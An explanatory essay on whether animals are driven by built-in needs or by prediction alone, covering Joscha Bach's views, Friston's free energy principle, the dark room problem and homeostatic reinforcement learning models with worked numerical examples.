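# Why animals are driven by built-in needs and not by prediction alone

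## The claim, where it comes from, and the terms it uses

Animals drink when they run short of water, eat when they run short of energy and, in many species, look for company after too long alone. Their brains also predict what they will see, hear and feel next, and correct those predictions when they turn out wrong. Cognitive scientists disagree about how needs and predictions are related. Some think an animal inherits a large set of needs and its predictions serve them. Others think prediction is more basic, and a need is a special kind of expectation. The dispute has spread to artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chatbots, get much of their ability from learning to predict the next piece of a text.

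The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made the case for needs in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Huberman Lab's *Joscha Bach* (2023) dates to 1 August 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he grants that organisms have "something like next frame prediction" for perception, which reduces sensory data to its main components and uses them to track the world. But he said that "hundreds of physiological and probably dozens of social and a few cognitive needs" ultimately direct behaviour, and that all of them are "built into the system as reflexes". People follow these needs until they can "transcend them" and do whatever serves their higher goals instead.

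Bach said this after he and Fridman had been marvelling at how well next-token prediction works (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Bach pointed out that the method is related to respectable ideas, including the old one that thinking is a kind of data compression. Prediction and compression are closely related because a file compresses well when each piece of it is easy to predict from the pieces before. Fridman asked whether next-token prediction was much more radical than that. Bach replied that the radical part was thinking compression "sufficient to produce all the desired behaviors", and that this "wouldn't work in biological organisms, I believe". He then gave the sentence about needs as his reason. He didn't list the needs or give a source for the numbers, so the claim was an opinion, though he had been building models of motivation for some twenty years.

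Bach had discussed language models two minutes earlier, when Fridman asked why someone studying how a machine might become self-aware shouldn't start from one. Bach called such models golems, after the clay servants of Jewish legend, because they carry out a task until some condition is met, with "nobody home". He suggested that one might give a child a traumatic message because it has no understanding of who is talking to whom. Its internal structure, he said, comes from "imitating structure on the internet" and not from the needs of a being that has to survive.

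Bach was not predicting that language models would fail. He told Fridman that he had no proof of any boundary between them and general intelligence, and he had said much the same about an earlier model, GPT-3, in Clearer Thinking's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), though he found the models ugly and wasteful of computing power. This concession about intelligence doesn't undermine the claim about needs, because a system could have any level of intelligence and still need nothing.

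### A thirsty rat

Most of the terms in this debate can be explained with the example of a rat that has gone a day without water. A *need* is a condition that an organism must keep satisfied and that changes its behaviour when it isn't met. The rat needs enough water. It loses water with every breath, so the sodium in its blood becomes more concentrated and drifts from its *set point*, the value around which the body holds it. *Homeostasis* means keeping such quantities near their set points. Some of this requires no behaviour, since the kidneys can release less water. But the rat also has to drink, and the push to do so is the *drive*, which gets stronger as the shortfall grows.

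*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), a simulation study based on the work of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, describes each need as a leaking storage tank with a current value and a set value. An agent with a large leak in one tank spends more of its time refilling that tank, which gives the agent the beginnings of a personality.

When water touches the rat's tongue, the rat swallows. This is a *reflex* in the strict sense, because inherited wiring fixes both the trigger and the response. The walk to the stream is not, because the rat had to learn the route. So when Bach describes hundreds of needs as reflexes, he must be using the word loosely, for any built-in link from a need to behaviour. The rat inherits an aversion to being dehydrated and the relief it gets from drinking.

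Learning theorists would call the water a source of *primary reward*, a signal that makes an outcome good or bad for a learner without prior learning. The sound of running water can come to please the rat too, but only after water has followed the sound a few times. Bach's own model of motivation, MicroPsi, makes the same distinction. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, the designer fixes the agent's needs in advance. A need that moves towards its target value sets off a pleasure signal, and one that moves away sets off displeasure. The agent learns its goals from these signals, which teach it which situations to seek and which to avoid. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bach similarly described real pain and pleasure as learning signals that one part of the brain sends to another to improve its performance.

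Suppose the rat goes to a pool it remembers and finds it dry. The difference between what it expected and what it received is a *prediction error*, and the rat will expect less of that pool next time. Its lack of water is also a difference, between the state of its blood and the set point. The two are easy to confuse, especially because control engineers call both "error". But a rat on the third day of a drought may predict its own dry mouth perfectly, so that its prediction error is close to zero while its thirst is at its worst.

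The usual measure of how badly a prediction went is *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. If the rat gave a probability of 0.9 to finding water in the pool and 0.1 to finding mud, its surprise is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, when it finds water and −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, when it finds mud. These figures are the same whether the rat has just drunk its fill or is near death. Thirst determines whether a rat sets off, and its predictions determine where it goes. If two rats have identical knowledge of the valley but one is sated and the other parched, only the parched one sets off. Two equally parched rats with different knowledge both set off, possibly in opposite directions.

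Bach drew the same distinction in 2022 on Clearer Thinking. He said a controller is a system with a preference for how something should be in the future. It becomes an agent when it also has a model of the future, because it can then work out that its actions lead to different futures and that some of these are preferable to others. Without the preference, the model would still work, but it would distinguish futures only by how probable they are.

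A *pure predictor* is a system trained only to assign high probability to recorded data, with no reward for what its outputs bring about. One trained on thousands of hours of film of rats beside a stream would learn that dehydrated rats walk to water, and it might come to forecast their movements better than any zoologist. But it would score just as well when a rat died of thirst as when it drank, provided it predicted both equally well. A language model is a pure predictor while it learns to predict text and stops being one in *post-training*, the later stage in which developers often reward the outputs they prefer. ChatGPT, the system Bach and Fridman mostly had in mind, had already gone through that stage, so its behavior is weak evidence about prediction alone.

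In one thought experiment, Bach imagined GPT-3 inside a robot. One module turns the sensor readings into a story about the robot, GPT-3 continues the story, and another module turns the continuation into movements. "You might also tell GPT-3 what the robot wants," he added, and he asked how the result would differ from an intelligent system. If someone writes into the story that the robot is low on charge and wants a socket, the most probable continuation has it looking for one. So a predictor can act on a want that something else supplies. But Bach also said that GPT-3 would have to work out how events change what the robot wants, so even in his sketch the predictor determines some of the wants.

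### Three claims and how each could fail

Bach's remarks contain three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that animals have many built-in needs is the easiest to test. It would be false if animals learned most of their apparent needs from a few bodily ones. For example, an infant that always gets milk in its mother's presence might come to want her company only because milk came with it, in which case the need for company would not have to be built in. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014) lean toward this view in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*. They object that MicroPsi hard-wires its physiological, social and cognitive needs alike, and they prefer a model that grounds motivation in the body. If animals still seek company that has never brought them food or warmth, they did not learn to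 want company from those bodily needs. The same test applies to information.

The general point could hold even if the figure of "hundreds" is badly wrong. Bach's own model has far fewer needs, which *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes as a "minimal" set, all active at the same time with different weights. But the model's short list doesn't show that animals also have only a few needs.

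The claim that prediction alone could not replace these needs is harder to test. A clear refutation would be a creature, simulated or real, that keeps itself fed, watered and out of danger with no objective except to predict its senses well. The difficulty is deciding what such a creature may start with. Its designer could give it a fixed expectation that its blood sodium will be normal, and it would then drink to make the expectation come true. Defenders of needs could say that this expectation is just a need under another name, but if they can always say that, nothing could count against their claim. A fairer rule is to ask whether experience can revise the expectation. An ordinary predictor that has been dehydrated for a week should come to expect dehydration and stop trying to correct it. If the expectation of normal sodium stays fixed whatever happens, it functions as a need and should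 count as one.

A second test is to study living animals with damage to the parts of the brain that register thirst. If such an animal can still predict where water is but is no longer inclined to drink it, that supports the claim. If it keeps drinking sensibly, guided only by its predictions, that is evidence against the claim.

The last claim is that a predictor trained only on data would not acquire needs. Bach never states it outright, but it is the natural reading of the golem passage, where he contrasts a structure that grew out of the needs of a living being with one that copies the internet. Refuting it would require finding a state in a language model, before any post-training, that works as a need does. The state would have to push behaviour towards correcting a shortfall, push harder the larger the shortfall, and do so even where the input text gives no cue for it. Fluent writing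 about thirst would not count, since any good predictor of human text can produce that.

Bach's views are in some tension here. Earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described language models as a deepfake of thought, then said that with enough data the fake becomes indistinguishable from the real thing and that "in many circumstances, it's going to be identical". If imitating thought can turn into thought, it isn't obvious why imitating desire can't turn into desire. He might answer, though he didn't in the interview, that thought depends on what a system computes, while a need also requires something that can run short.

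Some of these claims could also be true while others are false. Evolution may have given animals hundreds of needs because they took few resources and worked quickly, even if prediction could in principle have done the same job. It may also be that an organism could never get its motives from prediction but a language model could, because its data are so unusual. A newborn rat can learn only from its own senses, while a language model learns from billions of pages by people who were hungry, lonely or curious, and it might pick up their motives from their writing.

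### Bach's position in 2026

Bach returned to the subject in *EP 334 Worldviews*, a conversation with Jim Rutt released in February 2026 (The Jim Rutt Show, 2026). He still held that human motivation "cannot be reduced to a single drive", but his target was now the free energy principle rather than compression and next-token prediction. The principle is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that living things persist by minimising an upper bound on surprise. Bach called Friston's ideas excellent and allowed that people may be minimising free energy "in the limit". But he said that getting a cup of coffee or finding a life partner might matter more to him, and that his particular needs, body and surroundings shape his behaviour much more than any general principle of minimising surprise.

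This time Bach did not say how many needs there are, describe them as reflexes or discuss whether language models could acquire them. He also did not take back anything he had said in 2023. The interview was friendly, since Rutt is chairman emeritus of the institute that Bach founded, and Rutt agreed that the principle might be correct at a lower level without explaining what happens at higher ones. Still, Bach's claim about prediction has become milder. In 2023 he believed that prediction alone would not work in an organism. By 2026 he was saying that prediction explains less of what an organism does than the organism's needs do. That leaves room for the needs to be how living things keep surprise low in the long run, which some of Friston's defenders could accept.

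## The theoretical dispute: can prediction alone supply motives?

Many of Friston's defenders would say that a need is a kind of prediction, so that a thirsty rat drinks because it expects its blood sodium to be normal. If they are right, Bach's needs are not separate from prediction, and prediction alone can drive an organism. But an expectation strong enough to make a rat drink has to behave quite unlike the rat's other expectations, and much of the dispute is about whether it should still be called an expectation.

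### From prediction error to free energy

Predictive processing is easiest to understand as a theory of perception. A single pattern of light on the retina could have many causes, and the brain has to settle on a likely one. *The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical survey of the debate, explains that in this theory the brain does so with a stack of models, each of which predicts the activity of the level below. When a prediction fails, the error travels upwards and the higher level revises its guess. The brain also estimates how reliable each error is, which theorists call its *precision*. A visual error in thick fog has low precision, so it changes the brain's guess much less than the same error would in daylight.

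The brain can get rid of a prediction error by changing its model to fit the world, as in perception and learning, or by changing the world to fit the model. According to the theory, when someone is about to raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, gives low precision to the evidence that the arm is still hanging down, and leaves reflex circuits to move the muscles until the prediction comes true. The philosopher Andy Clark extends this account to desire. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), he treats his desire for a glass of water as a prediction that he is drinking one now.

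Friston's free energy principle applies the same idea to anything alive. It starts from surprise, written −log p(o) for a sensation o. With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits, so an event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise. An organism usually can't work out p(o), because it would have to add up every way in which the sensation could have come about. But it can work out its free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula as

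F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − log p(o)

Here s is the hidden cause of the sensation, q(s) is the organism's working guess about the cause, and p(s|o) is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same model. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o). It is zero when the guess is perfect and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on surprise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows how to rewrite F without the quantities the organism couldn't compute, using only the guess and the joint probability of cause and sensation, which the model supplies directly.

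Suppose a rat at a pool hears a rustle. Its model gives a 0.1 probability that a fox is near and a 0.9 probability that there is only wind. The probability of a rustle is 0.8 with a fox and 0.2 with wind. The total probability of a rustle is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, which corresponds to 1.94 bits of surprise. After hearing it, a perfect reasoner would put the chance of a fox at 31%. If the rat instead guesses even odds, its free energy is 2.06 bits. Correcting the guess to 31% would reduce this to 1.94 bits, the lowest value that changing the guess can achieve. To reduce it further, the rat has to act, for example by moving somewhere it hears only what its model predicts.

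### Why not stay in the dark?

The dark room problem is that a creature that only minimises surprise apparently ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since that would be the most predictable place. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the problem to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared a perfectly predicting cortex to nirvana, though he meant this as an observation and not an objection.

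Hunger in a dark room is very predictable, so it doesn't explain why a creature driven by prediction alone would leave, though it is most people's first answer. Sun and Firestone quote Klein's forecast of his own hunger there: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Thirst is similarly predictable for the rat on the third day of a drought.

Some numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose the dark room gives the reading that the creature expects with a probability of 0.99. That reading costs −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits. A foraging ground gives one of four equally likely readings, and each costs −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. So the surprise minimiser stays in the dark. Now give it an inborn expectation of being fed, with a probability of 0.95 against 0.05 for starving. Starving costs it 4.32 bits and being fed costs 0.07. If the room always starves it and the foraging ground always feeds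 it, the totals in bits are these:

| Inborn expectation | Stay in the dark and starve | Forage and be fed |
|---|---|---|
| None about food | 0.015 | 2.00 |
| Being fed, 0.95 | 4.34 | 2.07 |
| Starving, 0.95 | 0.09 | 6.32 |

The creature leaves the room if it expects to be fed. If it expects not to be fed, it stays and starves, and it would even avoid food. The rule of minimising surprise is the same in every row, so the difference in behaviour comes from the expectation. That expectation doesn't have to be especially strong, since any expected probability of being fed above about 0.8 makes the creature leave.

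This is a simplification. It adds the two surprises as though the reading and the meal were independent, compares single outcomes rather than the long-run averages the theory uses, and leaves out planning and learning.

### Expectations an animal inherits

Friston gave this kind of answer in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), which he, Thornton and Clark wrote as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, distinguished the variability of the sensory signals alone, H(s), from their average surprise relative to a model m, H(s|m). H(s) is lowest in a dark room, but H(s|m) also depends on the model, which includes the animal's whole inherited build, down to the wavelengths its eyes respond to. An animal whose model predicts a rich environment finds the dark room surprising and leaves. For species that evolved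 to live in caves, surprise is low in the dark.

Thornton, as the information theorist, complained that such an answer could accommodate any behaviour. He imagined four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the edge of the patch, another does nothing, a third wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag in a back room, and the last recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replied that evolution, or a sensible designer, would keep only the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark objected that a wood is home to many species, and he couldn't see how the principle would single out one of them as optimal. Friston acknowledged a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection, and called the principle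 "just a characterization of biological systems that exist".

Natural selection explains well why a rat would expect normal sodium. A defender of needs would also use it to explain why a rat needs normal sodium, so it can't favour one description over the other. The two accounts sometimes even share vocabulary. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* dismisses the dark room problem as a misunderstanding, then gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of innate prior beliefs. Bach could include both aversions, as worded, in his list of needs.

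The neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, whom *The Problems with Prediction* quotes, asked whether a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unfamiliar. The survey suggests that she has a deeper expectation of being fed and having resources, which outweighs what she has learned about her own circumstances. That probably explains why she takes the ticket, but the deeper expectation has not changed despite a lifetime of evidence against it.

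An early simulation by Friston and colleagues (2009), in which a car has to climb a hill, has the same feature. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes how the simulated agent first watches the correct sequence of events without being able to intervene, then becomes able to act and reproduces what it has learned to expect. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* objected that the car stops updating its expectations once it starts to act, and called this cheating. That seems harsh for a demonstration of how action can fulfil a prediction, but a car that went on learning might have come to expect the bottom of the valley.

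### Expectations that experience cannot shift

Sun and Firestone think that such explanations are either false or trivially true. They compare them to B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then explained nothing. Sun and Firestone worry that "prediction" is coming to explain just as little. It can be used to say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and that they seek company because the brain has a prior that brains don't like to be alone, a line Sun and Firestone quote from the predictive literature.

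Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answered that predictions differ in precision, and that some homeostatic predictions, which they call optimistic, have high precision from birth. An animal keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and because this expectation doesn't change, the animal has to forage.

The dark room example shows how much precision this takes. Suppose the creature treats its inborn 0.95 as if it had lived 20 days and eaten on 19 of them, and then counts each new day as further evidence. After four hungry days in the room, its probability of being fed is 19/24, or 0.79, which is just below the break-even point, so it stays in the room. The longer it starves, the less reason it has to go out, which is the reverse of how a drive works. If the inborn expectation counts for 20,000 days instead, the probability takes about 3,800 hungry days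 to fall below the break-even point, and the creature will have died long before then. The reply therefore works if the precision is too high for anything in the animal's lifetime to overcome, but that makes the expectation a need by the test of whether experience can revise it.

Van de Cruys and colleagues don't accept that goals and predictions are different kinds of thing. They point out that most human goals respond to evidence. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz and finds that she isn't will revise the prediction and give up the goal that went with it. They suggest that hunger strikers have a social or ideological expectation whose precision temporarily exceeds that of their expectations about the body. This is a reasonable account of how people acquire and lose particular goals. It also counts against a very long list of inherited expectations, since a few fixed ones plus a lot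 of learning might produce most of what people want, but it doesn't remove the need for those few.

Klein thinks that fixed predictions create a problem of their own. His chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* is named after David Hume, whose followers hold that beliefs never move anyone to act without a separate desire. Junker and colleagues summarise the argument as follows. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction must resist revision. Otherwise, when she is thirsty and hasn't drunk, she could remove the prediction error by ceasing to predict that she'll drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to revise the prediction at once. One could add exceptions for contaminated water, fasts and hunger strikes, but the list would be endless and nobody could have inherited all of it. If she has separate desires,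 she can stop wanting that water without revising her beliefs.

The argument is convincing against fixed predictions about behaviour but weaker against fixed predictions about the body. A woman who learns that her drink is contaminated has no reason to stop expecting her blood sodium to be normal, so she can keep that expectation and look for another drink. A defender of prediction can therefore answer the argument by fixing only the predictions about bodily quantities and letting the rest vary, but a fixed value for a bodily quantity, with flexible behaviour to restore it, is a set point.

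In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone then added a drip with the right balance of salts, a thermostat and whatever else the body requires to the room, and called the result the Homeostatic Room. No bodily expectation ever fails there, yet they doubt that anyone would stay. If they are right, bodily expectations are not enough, and the theory also needs inborn expectations about friends or variety, or some way of learning them. The thought experiment is also a problem for anyone who thinks all needs are bodily. It fits Bach's view, which counts social and cognitive needs separately, but nobody has tested whether people would stay in such a room.

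Their other objection concerns predictions that people hope are wrong. A man going out for the evening predicts that he will drink too much, so he carries less cash and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If people act to make their predictions come true, he should drink too much instead of taking precautions. Van de Cruys and colleagues had already written that the model also includes expectations about when to act on an error and when to revise the prediction. That might explain the man's precautions, but a model that separates predictions to bring about from predictions merely to believe has reintroduced the distinction between desire and belief.

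### Leaving the room to find things out

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), offered a reply that depends less on the body. An agent that wants low surprise over the long run should put up with some surprise now in order to learn how its surroundings work. To capture this, they use *expected free energy*, which scores a plan by the sensations it is likely to bring. In its simplest form,

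G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log probability of the outcome under the agent's preferences)

and the agent favours the plan with the lowest G. Information gain is the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change. An unexplored place offers a lot of it and a familiar dark room almost none, so curiosity comes out of the mathematics and nobody has to add it by hand.

Suppose the creature has three plans and chooses the one with the lowest score. It can stay in the dark, where it learns nothing and starves; go to a foraging ground it knows thoroughly, where it learns nothing and eats; or explore a barren valley, where it learns 2 bits and starves. If its preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to being fed, the plans score 4.32, 0.07 and 2.32, and it goes to eat. If it has no preference between being fed and starving, so that each has a probability of one half, the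 plans score 1, 1 and −1. Curiosity still gets it out of the dark, but it goes to the barren valley and starves because it has no preference for being fed.

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, which Friston co-wrote, reaches much the same result in general terms. An agent without preferences minimises free energy by matching its beliefs to its surroundings, while an agent with preferences reaches a different minimum, at which it also gets what it prefers. The paper says that expected free energy solves the dark room problem elegantly, and that a human phenotype does not expect to spend long periods in a dark room, though a bat might. The solution therefore still depends partly on an inherited expectation.

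Sun and Firestone also asked how long "the long run" is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and if the theory's defenders can choose freely, the theory could fit almost anything. Some of their examples don't seem to fit any of these choices, such as replaying a favourite song one knows by heart, or the trip that a terminally ill patient finally takes. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail. They said that the free energy principle is a framework for generating hypotheses and can't itself be tested. That seems a fair description of how scientists use it, and particular models built on it do make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. But a framework that is compatible with any set of preferences can't show that animals lack built-in needs. Experiments are needed to find out whether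 animals seek information for its own sake.

### Is an innate prior any different from a need?

Values and expectations can be translated into each other mathematically. The same LessWrong commenter explains that any bounded scale of value can become a probability distribution. If being fed is worth 2.94 units more than starving, making each outcome's probability proportional to e raised to its value gives 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for starving, as in the example above. A set point can also become an expectation. If a rat expects its blood sodium to follow a bell curve around the normal value, surprise rises with the square of the distance from normal, so a larger shortfall produces a stronger push, as a drive should. A narrower curve means higher precision and a more urgent need. Models that define reward by distance from set points use a similar quantity to this surprise.

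Any need can be described as a prior, so calling needs "priors" doesn't reduce their number or explain where they came from. Describing them this way does have one practical advantage. It puts hunger and curiosity in the same units, so an agent can weigh them against each other.

Junker and colleagues examined the newer models. The standard ones use three separate tables. Table A holds what the agent expects to observe in each state, table B holds how states follow from one another and from the agent's actions, and table C holds the outcomes it prefers. Experience updates A and B, but in most models it doesn't change C. In their example, an agent prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Such an agent has beliefs and desires in Hume's sense, although the literature calls both beliefs. They conclude that predictive processing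 cannot both rely on a single kind of mental state and give a complete account of action.

Attempts to remove the separation between preferences and predictions show why it is there, because the resulting agent can learn bad preferences. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and colleagues that comes about as close as anything in the literature to making motives from prediction alone. Its agent learns its preferences the way it learns everything else, by coming to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor in a village with one restaurant who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that he likes it, and eats it for the rest of his life. In the simulations, agents that ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal learned to seek out obstacles.

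A need differs observably from an expectation that an animal can revise, because an animal with only revisable expectations should never persistently want what it has learned not to expect. But behaviour alone could not distinguish a need from an expectation that experience can't change, so the remaining disagreement is about how the brain produces that behaviour.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, bases his objection on the brain's limited time and energy. In the strict form of the theory, higher levels of the brain receive only error signals. If the error signal is as detailed as the scene, the brain might as well send the scene. If it is much cruder, the brain needs many rounds of guessing, like a parent offering one food after another to a toddler who only says no, and this is too slow when a lion is approaching. Klein accepts that error signals are useful in some places, including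 motor control and learning from reward. His argument suggests that motivation by prediction alone would take too much time or energy, though he doesn't measure how much any real circuit would need.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) uses simulations to compare two ways of making an agent attend to a bodily need: raising the precision of the signals about it, or giving more weight to the preferred outcome. Changing precision affected what evidence the agent received and how it used that evidence, while changing preference affected which outcomes it sought. On the original layouts, a stronger preference helped agents that were struggling to survive but harmed agents that had been coping, apparently because it committed them too heavily to one need. It also changed what the agents learned, although the learning rule does not include preference, because an agent focused on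 relieving one need visits fewer bodily states. At least in a simulated animal, then, confidence in a signal and the wish to change it have different effects, so a theory that treats both as adjustments to prediction must still distinguish them.

Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compares agents that minimise expected free energy with agents that have no preferences and try to keep as wide a range of future states and actions as possible. The agents with preferences mostly stay near a single food source, where they can eat and remain fairly certain of what is going on. An agent that values having many options has a reason to avoid starving even without a preference for food, provided that starvation would limit its future options. This suggests that a designer might replace a long list of needs with one general aim, although that aim is to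 keep options open rather than to predict well.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave doubts that predictions or set points are enough to explain needs. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, describes the control centre of the British electricity grid, which predicts demand and has a set point, holding the supply at 400 kilovolts. If the power fails, the centre's wires and transistors stay intact until someone restores it. A bacterium that stops working falls apart, because its own activity keeps rebuilding it. Nave argues that only a system like the bacterium has its own existence as a goal. On her view, a fixed expectation of normal sodium, or a set point for it, would not by itself give a rat a need for sodium. The rat must also be the kind of thing that breaks down when its sodium level goes wrong.

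## Mathematical models and simulations of needs

A rat that is short of sodium has to learn where salt is and how to get there. Textbook models of homeostasis don't explain this learning, because in them a deviation from a set point just triggers a simple correction such as "go eat". Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, can explain how the rat learns a long route to a salt lick. But it takes the reward as given, so it doesn't explain why strong salt water attracts a depleted rat and repels a well-supplied one. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined the two approaches by calculating the reward from the state of the body.

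### Reward as a fall in drive

One model represents the body as a point in a space that has one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as glucose, temperature or the concentration of the blood. The set points for these quantities define a second point. The drive, D, is the distance between the two points, and the reward of an event is the amount by which it lowers D. An event that raises D has a negative reward and is therefore a punishment.

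Suppose a rat has set points of 100 for energy and for water, and D is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from its current state to those set points. With energy at 70 and water at 90, D is √(30² + 10²), or 31.6. Food worth 20 units of energy takes the rat to (90, 90), where D is 14.1, so the reward is 17.5. If the rat started at (95, 90), the same food would take it past its energy set point to (115, 90). D would rise from 11.2 to 18.0, so the reward would be −6.8.

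Some earlier models multiplied a fixed value of food by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always better. In this model, the reward grows with the size of the meal until the meal makes up the animal's deficit, then falls if the meal is any larger. Experimenters could test which of these happens in animals.

The main result is that an animal that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time. The proof is short. Take a path that starts with drive D₀ and ends at the set point, and discount the future, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ below 1. Every drive value along the way enters the total twice, once as the end of a step and once, multiplied by γ, as the start of the next step. Most of it cancels, which leaves

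total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

D₀ is the same for every path, so the path with the most reward is the one with the least deviation. If a path stops short of the set point, the formula includes an extra term for the remaining drive, though this term shrinks towards zero over a long life. The result also assumes that the animal correctly judges how each outcome will affect its body.

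For example, a rat with a drive of 30 might be able to reduce it to 10 and then to 0, or let it rise to 50 and then reduce it to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the direct path gives a total reward of 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29, and the detour gives −20 + 0.9 × 50 = 25. Without discounting, both paths give 30, because the reward for returning from 50 to 30 cancels the penalty for rising from 30 to 50. A rat that didn't discount would have no reason to avoid nearly dying of thirst, as long as it recovered afterwards.

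Discounting is necessary here only because Keramati and Gutkin defined reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each moment were instead the negative of the drive, an animal that didn't discount would still minimise its total deviation. Their conclusion that this explains why animals discount the future at all therefore seems too strong.

Straight-line distance is also just one choice. Their general formula is

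D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h* is a set point and h is the current value. Setting n = m = 2 gives straight-line distance, but matching what animals do takes n > m > 1. The table below gives the reward of the same 20 units of energy in different states. Only comparisons within a column mean anything, because the exponents change the scale.

| Energy, water | Reward with n = 2, m = 2 | Reward with n = 4, m = 2 |
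|---|---|---|
| 70, 100 (hungry) | 20.0 | 800 |
| 50, 100 (very hungry) | 20.0 | 1,600 |
| 70, 90 (hungry, slightly thirsty) | 17.5 | 764 |
| 70, 50 (hungry, very thirsty) | 7.3 | 155 |
| 95, 90 (nearly full) | −6.8 | −143 |

With straight-line distance, the meal has a value of 20 for a rat that is only hungry, however hungry it is. Making n larger than m makes the meal's value rise with hunger, which fits the finding that real rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. Making m larger than 1 lets one need suppress another, so severe thirst cuts the value of the meal from 800 to 155. Hunger similarly inhibits sexual behaviour in animals, and a calcium shortage reduces their appetite for phosphorus.

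The higher exponent also makes the rat cautious. When it is 30 units short of energy, a certain 10 units are worth 500 to it, but an even chance of 20 units or nothing is worth only 400 on average. The model produces all of these patterns with two adjustable numbers, which counts in its favour, although Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents knowing which patterns they had to produce.

### What prediction contributes

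Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment from 1980 that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, rats saw the same cue before every daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A thermostat couldn't do this, because the temperature is still normal when the cue appears. The simulated agents learned to warm up early because doing so reduced their total deviation from normal temperature over the next 24 hours.

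An agent of this kind may even deliberately move away from a set point for a while. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give fever as an example. A fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system return to normal, so the total deviation over the illness can be smaller than it would be without the fever.

In both examples, the drive determines what the animal does with its predictions. A fixed expectation of normal temperature could also determine this. Keramati and Gutkin themselves propose that drive equals surprise, if evolution has set the probability of each bodily state.

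The reward itself also depends on prediction. Water takes time to reach the blood, yet a thirsty animal finds it rewarding at once. In another experiment they simulated, thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then switched that key off and provided a yellow one. Animals that got water in the mouth for pecking the yellow key took to it quickly, while animals that got the same amount straight into the stomach never did, even though water satisfied thirst equally well by either route. The model reproduces this by basing the reward on the water the animal expects from the taste, and satiation on the water that actually arrives.

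### Salt and dopamine

Many neuroscientists think short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signal a prediction error about reward. If the body's needs determine reward, they should also affect these bursts. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, using earlier data on rats that were short of sodium. Such rats eagerly drink strong salt water, which they normally avoid. They like lithium chloride just as much, probably because the taste fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium. But they drink little potassium chloride.

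The simulated rats have a single need, for sodium. They start with an inborn guess about how much a salty taste will raise their sodium level, and they revise it as they learn the actual effect of each drink. The reward for a lick is the fall in drive that the rat expects from the taste. The prediction error is this reward minus the value the rat had already learned for that choice, minus a small penalty for the effort of drinking. Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model until potassium made up about a tenth of what the simulated rats drank, as it had in a ten-minute test with real rats. Then they compared the model's prediction errors with dopamine measurements.

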